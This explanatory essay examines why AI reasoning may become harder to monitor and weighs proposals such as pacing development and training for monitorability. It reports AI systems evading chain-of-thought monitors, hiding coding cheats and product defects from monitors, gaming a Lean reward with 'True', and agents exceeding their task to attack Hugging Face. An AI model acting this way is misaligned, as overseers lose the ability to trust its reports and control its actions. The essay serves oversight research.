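The two abilities could be connected because a model that needs its text to solve a problem has to combine that work with any instruction about how to write. If it can solve the problem silently, it can use the text for something unrelated, such as describing a sunlit desk. If so, a design that improved silent reasoning could also indirectly increase the model's control over what it writes. But the link is only a correlation, and a third factor, such as general capability, could explain both.

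The forecast depends on proxies that OpenAI calls imperfect. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the study compared models from GPT-5 to Astra, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Developers may also be able to change the trend. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that improved monitorability in three test models whose written reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI's forecast is therefore best read as a prediction of what will happen if developers continue as they are.

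### Which kind of abruptness, and who could have predicted it

The change was abrupt in calendar time. In March, the leading models had almost no control over their written reasoning. Six months later, Astra controlled most reasoning of moderate length.

Whether the change was above trend depends on the measure. The clearest break is in the time horizon without written reasoning, if AISI's estimate is roughly right. Epoch AI's index of broad capability had risen at a fairly steady rate for two years and shows no comparable break. People who watched only that index would have had no warning that the model's reasoning was about to become less informative.

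Controllability is harder to judge, because a percentage cannot rise above 100. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. They rose about 11-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about 8-fold from Sol to Astra. Extrapolating the first rise in odds would have predicted 68% for Astra, a little above the actual 60.9%, while extrapolating the rise in percentage points would have predicted 30.5%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Sol's score was already a serious warning, and the sharpest departure from the earlier pattern may have come with Sol rather than Astra.

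The evidence for a change in the kind of computation is weakest. Astra's reported loops change its design, but only modestly if Pachocki's figure is right. More of its reasoning happens before it writes, but that reasoning could use the same sorts of features and circuits as before. Researchers cannot settle this from behavioural tests or written reasoning. They would have to compare the internal computations of Astra and Sol.

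A forecast based on the results available in March would have been wrong. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives control scores of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on reasoning of about 10,000 characters. These scores are not directly comparable with those in OpenAI's September comparison, which used shorter texts, but they showed no sign of a rapid rise. Reinforcement learning had also reduced control in the March study, whereas control increased during Astra's training.

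A forecaster could still have expected some decline. Korbak and colleagues had described most of the relevant risks in 2025, and Ward and colleagues had measured a steady rise in what models could do silently. The March study had found more control in larger open-weight models, though OpenAI noted that the effect tapered off at larger sizes. None of this work showed how large the change would be or when it would happen. The best reason for caution was OpenAI's admission in March that it could not explain the low scores.

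According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety report found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

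## Proposals for keeping understanding in step with capability

OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent, if developers continue as they are. Companies could respond by slowing development, using AI to interpret AI, training models to write more informative reasoning, or disclosing how much reasoning their designs allow models to do without writing it down. In the lag calculation, slower development lengthens D, the time capability takes to double. The other proposals aim to shorten L, the time people need to understand a new model, or to keep L from growing.

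### Slowing or staging development

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task to attack Hugging Face. He hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and he expected interpretability to benefit from that time.

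How much companies would have to slow down depends on how far away those levels are. Suppose they are six doublings away and capability doubles every four months, so models reach them in two years. Stretching the doubling time to six months would gain one year, and stretching it to eight would gain two. If researchers still needed 12 months to understand a model, the newest model would be 8 times as capable as the newest one they understood if capability doubled every four months, 4 times if it doubled every six, and about 2.8 times if it doubled every eight.

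The extra time from a slowdown is useful only if researchers can learn from the models they already have. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The AlphaZero research supports his view, since people were still learning new concepts from the system about six years after it appeared. But Pachocki notes that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with progress in AI itself. For example, advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible, so a slowdown might also delay some safety methods.

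Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who have ongoing, employee-like access to a company and can check how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would later seek a wider agreement that includes China. Pachocki proposes turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into requirements they must meet before they continue. Until those requirements exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

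A limit on the average pace would not stop a single training run from producing a far stronger model than anyone expected. A safety bar would not prevent that first jump either, but developers would have to stop and study the new model before building a stronger one, much as the team at Fermi's pile took a measurement after each layer. The bar would protect understanding only if it included a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI released Astra even though it was less monitorable than its predecessor.

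Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks people have only a short time to secure critical ones. However, he wants them to do this with the best models already available, so the argument supports using current models quickly at least as much as training new ones.

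The political obstacles may be larger. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. It also reports that China's Global Times described the idea as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Companies could act without governments, though Amodei accepts that some coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed up with principles for legislation. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and calls even its best safety practices "still woefully inadequate".

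### Using AI to interpret AI

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger thought Olah's curve might keep rising or level off beyond human level for an "amplified overseer", a person working with AI assistants. AI assistants can already label more features than any team of people could, as they did for Claude 3 Sonnet. Hubinger also described "model diffing", a systematic comparison of two models that shows which high-level concepts differ between them. An overseer could use it to follow a model's changes during training instead of starting again with each new version.

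Human checking would still limit how quickly people can understand new models. Suppose people need 12 months to understand a model, and AI takes over nine-tenths of the work and does it instantly. The remaining tenth, which people check themselves, takes 1.2 months. If capability doubles every four months, the newest model will be only about 1.2 times as capable as the newest one people understand. But if AI also speeds up AI research until capability doubles every month, it will be about 2.3 times as capable. To narrow that gap, people would have to hand more of the checking to AI.

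They would then need to trust the interpreter. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, analyse this problem for AI monitors that read written reasoning. They compare a real monitor with the best possible one and prove that:

accuracy lost ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do after writing a given piece of reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges a known action, such as whether the action is cheating.

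A model that monitors itself has an information gap of zero, because it predicts its own behavior exactly. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Stickland and Korbak, in which a model trained to hide information in its reasoning was best at monitoring itself. The interpreter with the smallest information gap is therefore the least independent, and a model that is hiding something could report that it found nothing wrong. An older model that people trust more would be a safer choice, but it may not understand the new one. It would be only slightly weaker than the new model if progress were gradual, but could be much weaker after a sudden jump.

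People can test an interpreter on problems whose answers they know. Olah's team at OpenAI used an "auditing game" in which one researcher altered a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. An AI interpreter could play the same game many times, and people could count its successes. But the score would measure only how well it finds planted flaws, and an interpreter that recognised the game might be honest only while playing it.

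Explanations in plain words can also mislead. Researchers have built systems that translate a model's hidden states into text. Redwood Research does not count this text as readable if developers have trained the translator very strongly to include information about those states, because the words may come to encode something other than their ordinary meaning.

OpenAI plans to rely heavily on AI for safety research. It wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Pachocki suggests that people may need more powerful AI to develop a good theory of how models generalize from their training to new situations. But they would have to decide how far to trust the automated researcher before they had the theory that might help them judge it.

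### Training models to write informative reasoning

OpenAI has tried to keep its models' reasoning informative by not training on it directly, but this may not be enough. Drori, Marks and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that training only a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing, because a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. Bakker and Anwar propose a separate training stage that directly rewards monitorability.

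They reward the model for reasoning that helps to predict its output. The quantity they try to increase is conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | X). This is how much reading the reasoning, Z, reduces uncertainty about the output, O, for someone who already knows the prompt, X. The model answers each prompt several times, and attempt i earns:

reward = [log P(output i, given reasoning i) − log(average of P(output i, given reasoning k) over all attempts k)] ÷ length of output i

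Suppose the model makes four attempts. One output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.1 given the reasoning from each of the other three attempts. The average is 0.275, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.275), or about 1.07. If all four pieces of reasoning were so vague that the output had a probability of 0.3 given any of them, the reward would be zero.

The method needs no examples of bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to fool. Bakker and Anwar concentrate the training on the least informative reasoning and penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

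They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to reason more briefly. On hard science questions, an AI judge's rating of the completeness and readability of its reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the new training did not include, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

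Another model, with 7 billion parameters, had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide the cheating, because training rewarded it for getting past a monitor.

| Result on coding tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other answers wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%, mostly because there was less cheating. If the monitor had not improved, undetected cheating would still have fallen to about 26%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

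The third model was a customer-service agent for an invented company. Haskins and colleagues had trained it on documents describing how the company hides product defects and how a monitor reads the agent's reasoning. The agent learned to keep the defects out of its reasoning without seeing any examples of this. Anwar and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that the agent denied defects in 76% of trials. After 200 steps of a similar form of the new training, it disclosed them every time, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%. But there were no deceptive answers left to catch, so the 100% shows only that the monitor raised no false alarms.

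A more capable model might find ways to earn the reward without becoming more informative. To test this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B during training that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning texts containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Their estimate of mutual information was about a quarter higher than without the hint, though they did not consider the difference meaningful. An AI judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases.

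According to the earlier version of the paper, the training can also be unstable and tends to make reasoning longer, and anecdotal evidence suggests that it can encourage hidden codes. It had mixed effects on whether a model says that it recognises a test. The share of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning that mentioned being under evaluation rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with one setting and fell to 7.2% with another.

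Developers could repeat this training on each new model. It takes only a few hundred steps, so it could be a quick response to a sudden loss of monitorability. But it improves only the text. A model that decided silently could earn the reward by accurately describing what it was about to do. A monitor could use that description to stop a harmful action, but people still would not know how the model had reached its decision. The models in these experiments were also far weaker than Astra, which can do much more without writing.

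### Disclosing how much silent reasoning a design allows

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommended that companies publicly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would include models they use only internally. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, and could do so without seeing the designs by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

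A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's depth. That would have helped in the dispute over Astra, because Pachocki used GPT-4 for comparison, and outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth.

Redwood Research also wants companies to test whether their models can evade monitors. In one kind of test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed while doing an ordinary task. Researchers would first ask the model to hide the side task, then improve the instructions, then train it to hide the task. The training guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and say what evidence would convince them that a deeper design had not made a model harder to monitor.

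The depth measure has known faults. Redwood Research found that it closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models, but gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a misleadingly high value because of long chains of very small calculations. If AI agents already reason at length in hidden states, the measure might also miss a switch from text messages to messages made of hidden states. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate and whether they store shared memories as hidden states. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, examines memory as one of five sources of information for overseers.

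Disclosure could give early warning of a deeper design, but not of a model whose silent reasoning improved because of better pretraining. To detect such a model, Redwood Research suggests checking whether its ability without written reasoning has risen disproportionately compared with its general ability. Redwood Research also suggests reviews about every six months, but the rise in control over written reasoning that ended with Astra took only about that long. It suggests an extra review when a new design or training method significantly increases depth, but a change like Astra's might not trigger one.

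### Accepting results without following them

People can sometimes rely on an AI's work without understanding the AI or the work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by AI, many with machine-checked proofs. Such proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a proof passes, mathematicians can accept the theorem even if nobody can follow the argument. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why, so it would work just as well after a sudden jump in the AI's ability.

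Mathematicians still have to understand what the proof proves. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues asked a model to translate theorems into Lean and rewarded it whenever Lean accepted the result. The model could earn this reward with the statement "True", which is valid but unrelated to the original theorem. It learned to do this while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Readers of a machine-checked manuscript therefore need to compare the formal statement with the theorem it is meant to express. If a manuscript has no formal proof, they still have to follow the argument.

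Nobody has a similar check for a system's aims. It would require a formal definition of acceptable aims and a proof that billions of weights will produce them in every situation the system might meet. Pachocki separates "goal alignment", whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set, from "value alignment", whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. People can sometimes check goal alignment by looking at the finished work, but value alignment concerns situations that haven't happened yet, including ones in which the AI believes nobody is watching.

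Good conduct in one respect may also be weak evidence of good conduct in another. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits on their task. Correct proofs are no better as evidence of good aims, since a system with harmful aims could also write 722 correct proofs.

People could still restrict an AI they don't understand to work they can check, such as mathematics, and benefit from that work without having to trust the AI. But much of the demand for AI is for agents that use computers and carry out long projects, and these agents can do harm before anyone checks their work.
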